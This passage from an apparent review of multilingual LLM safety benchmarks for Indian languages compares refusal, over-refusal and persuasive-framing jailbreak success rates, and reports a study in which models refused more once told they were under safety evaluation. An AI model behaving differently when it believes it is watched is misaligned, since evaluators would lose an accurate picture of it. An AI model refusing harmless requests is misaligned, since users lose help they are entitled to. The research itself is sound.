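*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader comparison of newer models. Its benchmark has 45,000 items in twelve languages, and Bengali is again the only Indian one. The models had to identify harmful content in multiple-choice questions and also reply to requests directly. Ning and colleagues weighted mistakes by the severity of the harm and combined the results into a vulnerability score, where higher is worse. These scores are not unsafe-response rates, but they can show whether a model does worse in Bengali than in English.

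Eight of the nine models scored worse in Bengali than in English, with higher scores being worse. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English and 24.5 in Bengali, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 and 24.0. The gap was only 2.6 points for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 12.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Gaikwad's test, which had the worst Bengali score at 47.0. The exception was Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 27.6 in English and 23.4 in Bengali.

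The amount of text available in a language doesn't explain the whole pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best score in Thai (5.9) and its worst in Hungarian (28.3), although Ning and colleagues place both languages in the same middle tier of resources. An average for "low-resource languages" is therefore a poor substitute for testing each language.

*LinguaSafe* also reports that when a language model translated safety items without review, a sample check found errors in 71% of the Bengali items and 36% of the Malay ones. The full procedure, in which a model reviews and corrects its own translations before people refine them, cut the error rates to 12% and 3%. The standard was strict, because a translation also had to suit the culture and keep the original harmful intent.

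Two 2026 benchmarks focus on Bengali. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) combines harms specific to Bengali culture with changes of register, or level of formality. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) covers the different ways Bengali is written in practice, on the grounds that earlier work mostly treats it as a single language in a broad test. *IndicSafe* covers twelve languages, and its main results concern how consistent the answers are.

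### Four open models in five Indian languages

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, by a team at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science, Pilani, gives separate refusal rates for five scheduled languages. The team studied whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested, and its baseline measurements of their ordinary behavior are useful on their own.

The harmful requests come from IndicAlign, a public collection of training data for Indian languages. Claude Opus translated them, and the team scored the translations with a program that estimates quality without a reference translation. The average scores for the five languages were between 0.858 and 0.881 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team dropped one request altogether because Claude declined to translate it into Hindi, which left 199. The 200 harmless requests come from the same collection, which already had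 them in all six languages.

The four models were Google's Gemma-3-27B (27B means 27 billion weights), Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and Sarvam-M. Each model gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most probable next token, with no random sampling. Gemma-4-31B, a newer Google model, classified each answer as a refusal or not without being given the name of the model that wrote it.

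In the baseline condition, the only text before the request was a sentence telling the model that it was a helpful AI assistant. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused.

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9 | 79.9 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 64.8 | 66.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 59.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
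| Sarvam-M | 82.4 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 76.9 | 77.9 |

On average, the four models refuse 77.8% of plain harmful requests in English and 75.0% in the Indian languages. The gap is small because large differences between the models cancel out. Gemma refuses more often in every Indian language than in English, by 11 points on average, while Qwen3 refuses less often in every one, by 12 points on average.

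Qwen3 shows the largest drop in refusals from English to an Indian language. It refused 161 of the harmful requests in English and 127 in Kannada, a difference of 17 percentage points. The margin of error is about 9 points even when the calculation ignores the pairing of requests across languages, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Qwen2.5 refuses about as often in Hindi and Bengali as in English, but 10 to 16 percentage points less often in the three Dravidian languages, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Its refusal rate is 3 points higher in Hindi than in English, a difference of six requests that could easily be chance. Someone who tested it only in Hindi and Bengali, the two Indian languages in XSafety, would have concluded that its refusal transfers well to the languages of India.

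Sarvam-M, the only Indian model of the four, varies least. Its lowest rate is 76.9% in Telugu and its highest is 82.4% in English.

The researchers tested the differences with a regression that pooled the baseline with four other conditions. The regression compares the odds of refusal, which are the number of refusals divided by the number of other answers. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, 10 of the 20 differences between English and an Indian language were statistically significant. Gemma had significantly higher odds of refusal in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada than in English. Qwen3 had significantly lower odds in every Indian language except Hindi, and Qwen2.5 had significantly lower odds in the three Dravidian languages. None of Sarvam-M's differences was significant. In Kannada, the odds were 5.3 times the English odds for Gemma and 0.59 times the English odds for Qwen3, so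 the direction of the difference depends on the model.

These refusal rates do not directly measure how often the models gave unsafe responses. Qwen3 complied with 36.2% of harmful requests in Kannada, but the judge did not assess how harmful those answers were, and some may have been useless. Indian scripts often need more tokens than English for the same content, and 12% to 22% of Qwen2.5's answers to harmful requests in the Dravidian languages were cut off at the length limit. The researchers judged these answers like the rest. Most were probably attempts to answer, since refusals are usually short, but a long attempt can still be repetitive or wrong.

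The English rates are also far below the 99% that GPT-4 achieved on AdvBench in 2023. Possible reasons are that the open models had weaker safety training and that the requests were milder and less clearly deserved refusal. The published rates cannot be used to separate these two effects.

### Refusal of harmless requests in the same languages

Gemma's high refusal rates in Telugu and Kannada could mean that it recognises harm better in those languages, or that it refuses more requests of every kind. To help distinguish between these explanations, the next table gives the over-refusal rate on the 200 harmless requests, in percent, under the same baseline condition.

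| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Sarvam-M | 1.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Every model refuses harmless requests more often in every Indian language than in English. The average refusal rate is 6.9% for the Indian languages and 1.6% for English. All 20 comparisons are significant in the pooled regression, so this pattern is more consistent than the one for harmful requests.

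Subtracting the over-refusal rate from the refusal rate for harmful requests gives a rough measure of how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Gemma scores 70.9 points in English, 79.0 in Telugu and 78.5 in Kannada. Compared with English, its refusal of harmful requests in Telugu and Kannada rises by more than its refusal of harmless ones, so general reluctance explains only part of the increase.

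Qwen2.5's refusal rate in Telugu is 11.6 points lower than in English for harmful requests and 12.5 points higher for harmless ones, and its score falls from 73.4 to 49.3. Making the model more cautious overall would fix its under-refusal of harmful requests but lead it to refuse even more harmless ones. Qwen3's score drops from 79.4 in English to 57.3 in Kannada, mostly because it refuses fewer harmful requests. Even Sarvam-M, which is consistent across languages on harmful requests, falls from 80.9 in English to 71.4 in Bengali and Kannada.

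In both tables, the judge counted any answer that offered no substantive help as a refusal. A model that misunderstood a harmless Kannada question, or replied that it didn't know, could therefore appear over-cautious. On harmful requests, the same rule would count such failures as refusals. If models fail more often in the Indian languages, as seems likely, the rule inflates their refusal rates there and makes any shortfall against English look too small.

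### Doubts about the Telugu labels

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* checked the judge with a second language model and native speakers. One speaker of each Indian language marked 320 labels as correct or incorrect. Cohen's kappa between speaker and judge ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Kannada, but was 0.56 in Telugu.

In all 68 Telugu disagreements, the judge labeled the answer a refusal and the speaker thought the model had complied. If the speaker was right, Telugu refusal is lower than the rates in the tables. Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 would then have larger gaps on harmful requests, and Gemma's lead over English might shrink or disappear. Gemma's 93.0% refusal rate in Kannada is better supported, since the Kannada speaker agreed with 94.1% of the labels.

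The problem may be narrower than the kappa suggests. Each language's sample had 16 requests with 20 answers each, and four requests account for 46 of the Telugu disagreements. On the other twelve, the speaker and the judge agreed about 91% of the time, only slightly less often than in Tamil. The sample mixed harmful and harmless requests, and the published breakdown doesn't show which kind the four were, so it can't be used to correct the Telugu refusal or over-refusal rate.

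The second judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, agreed with the first on 93.9% of the Telugu answers in its sample (kappa 0.88), so Telugu did not stand out in this comparison. Two language models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a speaker's opinion, though a single speaker can be unusually strict. All of the speakers could see the judge's label before giving their own opinion, which probably made them more likely to agree with it, so the high kappas in the other languages may be somewhat too high.

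### The effect of announcing a test

The main experiment in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* repeated every request with each of four notes in front of it. The first said that the developer was logging answers to improve the product. The second said that an AI safety team was reviewing the logs for compliance with usage policies. The third was a line of technical-looking text that identified the session as a safety evaluation. The fourth said openly that this was a formal safety evaluation, that reviewers were scoring the model on whether it complied with harmful requests, and that unsafe answers counted as failures.

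Averaged over all four models and six languages, the notes raised refusal of harmful requests by 2.5, 7.1, 9.0 and 13.8 points respectively. The open announcement raised refusal for every model in every language, significantly in 23 of the 24 cases. The exception was Gemma in Telugu, which already refused 91.5% of the harmful requests without a note. Qwen3 in Kannada changed the most. It refused 50 requests that it had answered without the note, and never switched from refusing to answering.

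Refusal rose by an average of 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English. The larger increase in the Indian languages comes entirely from the other three models, because Gemma's refusal rate rose more in English than in any Indian language. The increases tended to be largest where refusal had been lowest, so the announcement narrowed the differences between languages. The table shows the average refusal rate for harmful requests in the five Indian languages minus the rate in English, in percentage points.

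| Model | Without a note | With an announced test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +11.2 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | −12.5 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −6.5 | +2.1 |
| Sarvam-M | −3.3 | +0.9 |

When the instruction mentions a safety evaluation, Qwen3's average shortfall in Indian languages shrinks from 12.5 points to about 3, and the smaller shortfalls of Qwen2.5 and Sarvam-M become slight leads. Testing only with such an instruction would have shown little or no sign that these models are less safe in Indian languages.

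The announcement also made models refuse more harmless requests. Over-refusal rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages, but by only 1.1 points in English. Sarvam-M's odds of refusing roughly doubled for both harmful and harmless requests, which the researchers describe as general caution, while the two Qwen models were more selective.

Knowing about the test may not have caused the whole change. The open announcement also specifies which behavior counts as failure, and a model might follow that as it would any instruction to be careful. The first two notes allow a cleaner comparison, because both mention logging and neither contains the word "test" or "evaluation". Refusal was 4.6 points higher with the safety team's note (95% interval 3.6 to 5.7), but that note also mentions usage policies, which could prompt refusals. The researchers had also checked only the English, Hindi and Bengali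 wording of the notes. The Tamil, Telugu and Kannada versions were drafts that relied on machine translation, and clumsy or unusually forceful phrasing could change the size of the effect in those languages.

Published refusal rates usually come from tests without such a note. They would still be too high if models recognised the test from the requests alone and became more careful. According to the study's review of earlier work in English, leading models can tell tests from real use better than chance, but one 2026 paper found that models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. The experiment in Indian languages shows how models react to an announced test. It does not measure how often they notice an unannounced one, so subtracting 14.4 points from a published rate would be a mistake.

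Testers should report the exact text that comes before the request and keep its meaning the same in every language. Otherwise, a test that gave Qwen3 a safety notice in Kannada but none in English would show a refusal rate 8 points higher in Kannada, even though the model refuses less in Kannada under equal conditions.

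## Inconsistent answers and refusal of harmless requests across twelve languages

IndicSafe, a benchmark from March 2026, covers twelve of the 22 languages in the Eighth Schedule: Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Gujarati, Odia, Punjabi, Nepali and Urdu. Its prompts were written for India, and many concern caste, religion or Indian politics.

### The prompts and the four labels

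The team wrote 500 prompts in English, and native speakers translated them into all twelve languages. The prompts fall into nine categories. Seven cover harmful instructions, health misinformation, hate speech, political manipulation, religious provocation, gender and caste discrimination, and conspiracy theories. The eighth contains tricky or ambiguous prompts, and the ninth is a control group of 125 harmless questions, such as one about the capital of Kerala. Ten models answered every prompt in every language, and GPT-4o labeled each of the 60,000 answers safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous.

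The safe and refusal labels overlap, because an answer counts as safe if it is correct and harmless or if it contains an appropriate refusal. In the published Kannada examples, GPT-4o gave the safe label to a reply that condemned arson and the refusal label to one that declined to teach shoplifting, though neither reply helped with a crime. The unsafe label also covers factual errors, so naming the wrong capital for Kerala counts as unsafe.

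Across all models and languages, 50.5% of the answers were safe, 18.7% were unsafe, 18.4% were refusals and 12.4% were ambiguous. The table gives the percentages for each model, and the last column shows how consistent each model's labels were across languages.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 83.7 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 84.8 |
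| Llama 4 (Meta) | 78.7 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 79.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.4 | 2.6 | 27.1 | 9.9 | 77.1 |
| Command A (Cohere) | 59.2 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini (OpenAI) | 58.5 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 4.7 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 56.9 | 7.6 | 22.1 | 13.4 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 56.4 | 8.7 | 22.7 | 12.2 | 66.6 |
| Command R (Cohere) | 33.8 | 33.5 | 11.2 | 21.5 | 58.2 |
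| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | 12.9 | 45.5 | 35.3 | 6.4 | 58.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B (Alibaba) | 4.6 | 49.5 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 63.8 |

The pooled unsafe rate of 18.7% depends heavily on the choice of models. Command R, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 account for 69% of the unsafe labels, and the other seven models average 8.4%. Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 are small, and both were about two years old when the results came out. xAI has since deprecated Grok-3, which was among the models with the fewest unsafe labels.

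A quarter of the prompts are harmless, so none of these figures is the rate of unsafe responses to harmful prompts. If no harmless prompt had drawn an unsafe label, the pooled rate on the remaining prompts would be 25%. That assumption looks wrong for Qwen 1.5. Only 4.6% of its answers were safe, so even if all of those answered harmless prompts, at least 81% of its answers to harmless prompts got some other label. A good deal of its unsafe score probably reflects a lack of ability.

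GPT-4o also made mistakes as the judge. In a sample of 400 labeled answers, the team found 33 unsafe ones that it had labeled safe and 15 harmless ones that it had labeled unsafe. If the sample is representative, the pooled unsafe share should be closer to 23%. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which told human annotators, but not GPT-4o, to choose "unsafe" for an answer that felt 60/40 unsafe. Kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators averages about 0.64, and ranges from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. The annotators could use Google Translate, so some may not have read every language fluently.

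### What 12.8% agreement means

The abstract reports that cross-language agreement is "just 12.8%", the share of prompts for which a model's answers got the same label in all twelve languages. The paper concludes from this figure that safety judgments diverge about 90% of the time.

Twelve matches out of twelve is a very strict test. Suppose each language independently gives a prompt its usual label 84% of the time. The chance that all twelve do so is

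0.84¹² ≈ 0.12

which is almost exactly the reported figure. A model can therefore behave the same way in about ten languages out of twelve and still fail the test on most prompts. The result would also fall if the team added more languages, even if the models stayed the same.

The consistency column in the table is more informative. It is easiest to read as the average share of languages that give a prompt its most common label: about ten of twelve for Grok-3 and seven of twelve for Mistral 7B. The paper's other measure, entropy, fits this reading. For one prompt it is

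H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of languages with label k. H is 0 when all the languages agree and 2 when three languages fall under each of the four labels. Grok-3 averages 0.51, between the values for one dissenting language (0.41) and two (0.65). Mistral 7B averages 1.35, close to the value for a split of seven, three and two.

If languages varied independently at these rates, the ten models would average about 3% exact agreement, a quarter of the observed rate. The disagreements must therefore be concentrated in some prompts, while others get the same label in nearly every language. Entropy was above 1.8 for 11.2% of prompts. One of the five prompts with the most varied labels is about whether blocking social media apps is necessary for India's national security, a policy question with no obviously correct label.

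Measurement error also lowers exact agreement. The judge made 48 errors in the sample of 400, a rate of 12%. If such errors were random, even a perfectly consistent model would get twelve identical labels only 0.88¹², or 22%, of the time. Translation errors add to the problem. Reviewers checked 720 translations and replaced 28. If the unchecked ones were equally faulty, about a third of the prompts would still have a bad translation in at least one language, though this doesn't always change the label.

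So the 12.8% figure overstates the models' inconsistency, which is still considerable. Even Claude Sonnet 4's label differs from the usual one in nearly three languages out of twelve. Consistent behavior isn't always good, though. Qwen 1.5's safe rate varies least between languages (a standard deviation of 4 points, against 14 for Command A) because the model gives few safe answers in any of them.

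### Refusing harmless questions

The 125 control questions directly measure over-refusal. On average, the models refused between 4% and 9% of them, which is similar to the 6.9% average for the four open models in five Indian languages. Some individual rates were very high. Mistral 7B refused 77 of the 125 questions (61.6%) in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia.

Qwen 1.5 has six of the ten highest refusal rates for harmless questions, from 21.6% in Bengali to 33.6% in Hindi. Hindi has more digital text than any other language in the test, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain why Qwen's rate is highest there. The remaining one is Llama 4's rate of 23.2% in Telugu, even though Llama 4 has the second-highest safe rate overall. Grok-3 and GPT-4o Mini refused the fewest harmless questions.

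*PowerBench* (2026), a test of requests that would shift power between people, cites earlier English work in which models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones. Mistral 7B was an exception in IndicSafe. It refused more often than any other model, but 45.5% of its answers were still unsafe.

### Odia, Kannada and Punjabi

The team singles out Odia, Kannada and Punjabi for high rates of ambiguous answers and refusals. The evidence is strongest for Odia, where the problem affects models from three companies. GPT-4o labeled as ambiguous 53.8% of Qwen 1.5's Odia answers, 38.2% of Command A's, 36.2% of Command R's, 35.4% of Llama 3.3's and 33.4% of Llama 3.1's. Llama 3.3 averaged only about 10% across the other eleven languages. In Punjabi, the rate was about 34% for both Qwen 1.5 and Command R. None of the ten highest rates is for Kannada.

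An ambiguous answer may be vague, contradictory, incomplete, nonsensical or a half-hearted refusal. According to the annotators' notes, 80% of the ambiguous answers contained hedging or uncertain wording. Others broke off, like a Kannada answer about religious conversion that ended before it took a position.

The paper suggests that models do worse in these languages because there is less training data for them, but the results only partly match the languages' digital resources. On the resource scale from 0 to 5, Odia and Punjabi are in class 3, but Kannada is in class 5 with Hindi. Nepali, in class 2, has the fewest resources of the twelve, yet it isn't on the team's list. The team ruled out one technical cause, characters that a tokenizer cannot represent.

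### No English results

The team wrote IndicSafe's prompts in English and describes them as the reference, but the paper's tables, including those in the appendices, give no results for English. IndicSafe therefore measures how much models vary among twelve Indian languages, but it cannot show how far their safety in any of these languages falls short of their safety in English. The paper's conclusion that models aligned in English cannot be assumed to behave safely in other languages may still be true.

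Gemma's lower refusal rate in English in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* shows that the direction of the gap can't be assumed. Models can also refuse a substantial share of harmless requests in English. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), three openly available models refused 6.4%, 10.3% and 20.8% of harmless English requests that closely resembled harmful ones. Those requests were probably harder to distinguish from harmful ones than a question about a state capital is, so the rates can't serve as a baseline for IndicSafe. Without an English run, we can't tell how much of Qwen 1.5's 33.6% in Hindi is due to the language.

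### Less safe and less helpful in the same language

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, reported that GPT-4 gave more harmful answers in some languages and was also less useful in them. They machine-translated harmful English requests into nine high-resource languages and nine low-resource ones, including Urdu. In Urdu, 28% of the answers were irrelevant and 27% of the relevant ones were harmful, so about 19% of all Urdu answers were harmful. In the high-resource languages, at most 2% of the answers were irrelevant and at most 2% of the relevant ones were harmful. The translation model was fairly small and may have caused some of the irrelevant answers.

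One explanation is that the model only partly understands the request. It may understand a harmful request well enough to answer but miss the cues that would have triggered a refusal, and it may misunderstand another request entirely. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in African languages, with an English baseline and a separate label for off-target answers. When harmful requests were sent directly, refusals fell from an average of 78.1% in English to 62.7% in six African languages. Most of the lost refusals became confused, off-target answers, which rose from 6.1% to 20.1%, while harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%.

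Some models got worse on both harmful and harmless requests, which the averages do not show. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2% of one set of translated requests in English and 58% in Yoruba. On harmless requests, its off-target answers rose from 12% in English to 46% in Yoruba, and the share it properly answered fell from 47% to 39%. These rates are rough, because the judge agreed with native speakers on only about 61% of Yoruba answers from other models. They still show how useful an English baseline and a label for off-target answers would have been in IndicSafe.

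Confusion alone does not explain over-refusal, since a confused model could ramble instead of refusing. A hypothetical model might give every request a harm score and refuse those above a cutoff of 1.5. If scores in English are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones, the model wrongly refuses 7% of harmless requests and wrongly accepts 7% of harmful ones. If harmful requests in Odia average only 1.5 and nothing else changes, the model still refuses 7% of harmless requests but accepts half of the harmful ones. Moving the cutoff to 0.75, halfway between the two Odia averages, makes both error rates 23%.

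The numbers are invented, but *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that models often separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. Lowering the cutoff in Odia would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, as would more caution for Qwen2.5 in Telugu. Reducing both requires a model that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Odia.

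## Refusal when harmful requests are framed persuasively

A model may refuse a plain harmful request but answer the same one once the user gives a reason for asking, which tests using only plain requests would miss. Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 10% of Bengali requests about illegal activities when they were worded plainly, and to 84% when the same requests were framed persuasively. In the joint test by government institutes, Vij and colleagues also found that protection against adversarial wording was the weakest of the safeguards they compared.

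### Six framings in four Indian languages

The Qwen3 figures come from *IndicSafeEval*, published in September 2026. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to rewrite 300 harmful English questions, 30 in each of ten categories, once for each of six kinds of persuasive framing. Google Translate turned the resulting 1,800 prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Translating English attacks is a reasonable method, since Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report in *IndicJR* that such attacks transfer strongly to Indian languages.

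Five open models answered the prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer from 1 to 5. A clear refusal or a safe redirection gets a 1, a cautious general reply a 2, and partial help a 3. Answers with content that the policy forbids get a 4 or 5, and the attack success rate is the share of answers scored 4 or 5. Three of the models also answered the 300 plain questions.

The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 4 or 5. The English rates for persuasive requests are averages over the six framings. Nanda-10B is a Hindi-English chat model built on Meta's Llama 3.

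| Model | Requests | English | Hindi | Bengali | Marathi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | plain | 39.0 | 33.0 | 39.3 | 35.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | persuasive | 85.4 | 75.3 | 81.7 | 74.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | plain | 37.7 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | persuasive | 77.9 | 78.3 | 79.9 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | plain | 27.0 | 51.7 | 57.0 | 63.7 | 60.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | persuasive | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 65.1 |
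| Sarvam-M | persuasive | 50.3 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| Nanda-10B | persuasive | 50.3 | 68.3 | 26.1 | 37.7 | 23.2 |

The paper's text names Marathi as Qwen3's most vulnerable language, at 78.9%, but its tables put Bengali about a point higher.

The rates for plain requests are high partly because some of the questions are mild, such as those about political lobbying and personal financial advice. When the lobbying questions were asked plainly in English, the three models answered at least 93% of them in ways that broke the policy. The comparison between plain and persuasive requests is still fair because both use the same questions.

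Larger models resisted persuasive requests better but still often complied. On questions about physical harm, these requests succeeded 46.8% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B and 46.1% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, averaged over the four Indian languages, compared with 75% to 83% for the smaller models other than Nanda.

### The language gap with and without persuasion

On plain requests, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers is 25 to 37 percentage points higher in the Indian languages than in English. With persuasive framing, the gap shrinks to between −2 and +4 points, because the English rate rises by 40 points and the Indian rates by only 11 on average. ChatGPT's gap between Bengali and English had narrowed in the same way in MultiJail.

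Llama's success rates under persuasive framings in Hindi and Bengali may also be too low. For financial advice, seven of the twelve combinations of framing and language have a success rate of zero, although the model answered 77% of the plain Hindi questions and 60% of the plain Bengali ones. Either Llama refused every request under some framings or something went wrong in the run. Excluding financial advice, the gap is about 9 points in Hindi and 8 in Bengali.

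Qwen3's rates in Indian languages differ from its English rates by less than 5 points on both kinds of request, which is about the margin of error for a single rate based on 300 questions. *IndicSafeEval* describes plain requests in Indian languages as much more successful than English ones for all three models, but its table supports this only for Llama, and for Gemma in Punjabi.

Gemma's rate in Punjabi is 22 points higher than in English on plain requests but 21 points lower on persuasive ones, because persuasion raised the rate by 46 points in English and only 3 in Punjabi.

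Sarvam-M appears to have the largest gap under persuasion, at 17 to 24 points, but its English figures are doubtful. With 30 questions per category, each success rate should correspond to a whole number of answers, as it does for Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama. Sarvam-M's English rate of 88.5% in one category would mean 26.55 successful answers out of 30. Nanda's English figures have the same problem, so neither model's gap is reliable.

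### How better language ability can raise attack success

The team suggests that models are easier to persuade in languages they handle well, and that low success rates in Punjabi and Marathi may reflect weak language ability. This is plausible because a model has to understand a justification before the justification can affect its answer, and has to write the language well enough to produce usable harmful content.

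A small experiment supports the point about writing. The team repeated the persuasive Punjabi requests about illegal activities with an instruction to answer in English, and the success rate rose from 68.9% to 82.2%. The team does not name the model, but the lower figure matches Gemma's result. Gemma's success rate for the English versions of these requests was 88.9%, so changing only the language of the answer closed two-thirds of the gap between Punjabi and English. The instruction may itself have made the model more compliant, because it was an additional order to respond.

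Nawal and colleagues tested whether four small open models understood harmful requests by asking them to summarise the goal of each one. The models identified 99% of the goals in English, but 10% to 48% in four low-resource languages, none of them Indian. When a model had understood a request, harmful answers were about as common in those languages (71%) as in English (68%). When it had not, they were less common in those languages (54%) than in English (64%). The models gave these answers after a web page containing harmful help had been retrieved, which may explain how they could answer harmfully without understanding the request.

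To separate refusal from weak answers in the persuasion test, let r be the share of answers that the judge scored as refusals, and h the share of the remaining answers that it scored as harmful. Then

attack success rate = (1 − r) × h

The next table applies this to three models, in percent.

| Model | Language | Scored as refusals (r) | Harmful among the rest (h) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
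| Gemma3-4B | Bengali | 9.6 | 90.4 | 81.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | Punjabi | 20.1 | 80.0 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hindi | 15.3 | 84.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Punjabi | 3.4 | 67.4 | 65.1 |
| Nanda-10B | Hindi | 15.0 | 80.4 | 68.3 |
| Nanda-10B | Marathi | 26.0 | 50.9 | 37.7 |
| Nanda-10B | Bengali | 59.5 | 64.6 | 26.1 |
| Nanda-10B | Punjabi | 55.0 | 51.6 | 23.2 |

Llama refuses less often in Punjabi than in Hindi. The attack success rate is lower in Punjabi only because more of Llama's Punjabi answers stop at partial help. If partial help counted as success, the Punjabi rate would rise from 65% to 90%, going from the lowest of Llama's rates in the four Indian languages to the highest. The team counts partial help as unsafe when it measures agreement between the judge and human annotators, but not when it calculates attack success rates.

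Qwen3's answers show a similar difference in quality that its success rates don't capture. When Gemini ranked Qwen3's answers to the same persuasive requests in the four Indian languages by harmfulness, it rated the Punjabi answer least harmful about 95% of the time, even though Qwen3's success rate in Punjabi was only a few points below its rates in the other languages. The ranking may partly reflect how well Gemini reads Punjabi.

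Other results do not fit the idea that weak ability in a language protects a model. Gemma gave harmful answers to 61% of plain Punjabi requests, far more than in any other language, so it could write harmful content in Punjabi. In the physical-harm test, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 34.8% of the time in Hindi and 52.2% in Punjabi, although Hindi has far more digital text.

Translation could also explain some of the differences. Native speakers rated 50 translated prompts per language for how well they preserved the harmful intent, on a scale from 1 to 5. Bengali scored highest (4.89), followed by Marathi (4.78), Hindi (4.67) and Punjabi (4.59). Average attack success rates across the four models other than Nanda follow the same order. Each language had only one annotator, so the ratings may not be comparable across languages, but some of the Punjabi prompts may have been weaker attacks.

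### Nanda's refusals in Bengali

The team uses Nanda as its main example of weak language ability lowering a success rate. Persuasive requests to Nanda succeeded 68.3% of the time in Hindi, one of its two main training languages, but 26.1% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi.

Taken at face value, the scores indicate that Nanda is safer in Bengali because it refuses more, rather than because of weak ability. The judge scored 59.5% of its Bengali answers as refusals, about four times the share in Hindi. Even if the remaining Bengali answers had been harmful as often as the Hindi ones, the success rate would have risen only to about 33%. Weak ability is a better explanation for Marathi, where the judge scored only 26% of the answers as refusals but about half of the rest fell short of full harm.

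It is unclear, though, how many of the Bengali refusals were real. The judge's scale has no category for unusable answers, so the judge might well have given a 1 to a reply saying that Nanda cannot read Bengali, and a 1 or 2 to an off-topic reply.

Such replies are common among small models. When Nawal and colleagues required answers in Hindi, they automatically classified 31% of the small open models' non-harmful answers as genuine refusals, 26% as declining because of language difficulties and 39% as unusable. If Nanda's Bengali answers that scored below 4 had the same mix, genuine refusals would make up about 23% of all its Bengali answers, not much more than the 15% in Hindi. This is only a rough illustration because the models and requests differed.

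Nanda's refusal rate also varies across the six framings, from 48% to 74% in Bengali and from 39% to 75% in Punjabi. This suggests that at least some of the refusals were real, because a model that could not read the language would probably decline at a more even rate. The framing with the highest refusal rate in Bengali had a rate of only 13% in Hindi, Nanda's stronger language, so whatever triggered the refusals in Bengali did not have the same effect in Hindi.

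The human check does not settle the question. Two native speakers per language scored 100 answers, and the human success rates were 4 to 8 points below the judge's. The team describes the samples as random, but the judge's success rate was 88% in the Bengali sample, compared with 66% in the full Bengali results, and 54% in the Hindi sample, compared with 72% in the full Hindi results. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such large differences, so the samples may contain too few or too many of Nanda's answers. The annotators also used the judge's scale, which has no category for unusable answers.

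Harmless Bengali questions would help to show whether Nanda is declining the harmful content or the language.

### Attacks that mix languages

*Mātṛkā* (Emani and Manjusha, 2025) tested five open models on 270 questions with two sets of adversarial prompts. Many of the prompts combined Hindi or Sanskrit with other languages. A safety classifier from Meta judged the answers. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

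| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 30.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 39.6 | 22.2 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B (Google) | 47.8 | 44.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B (Mistral AI) | 63.3 | 48.1 |

Results vary widely between models, and gpt-oss-120b shows that an openly available model can resist most of these prompts. But Emani and Manjusha give no results for individual languages and no English baseline, so their rates cannot show whether Hindi or Sanskrit made any of the models less safe.

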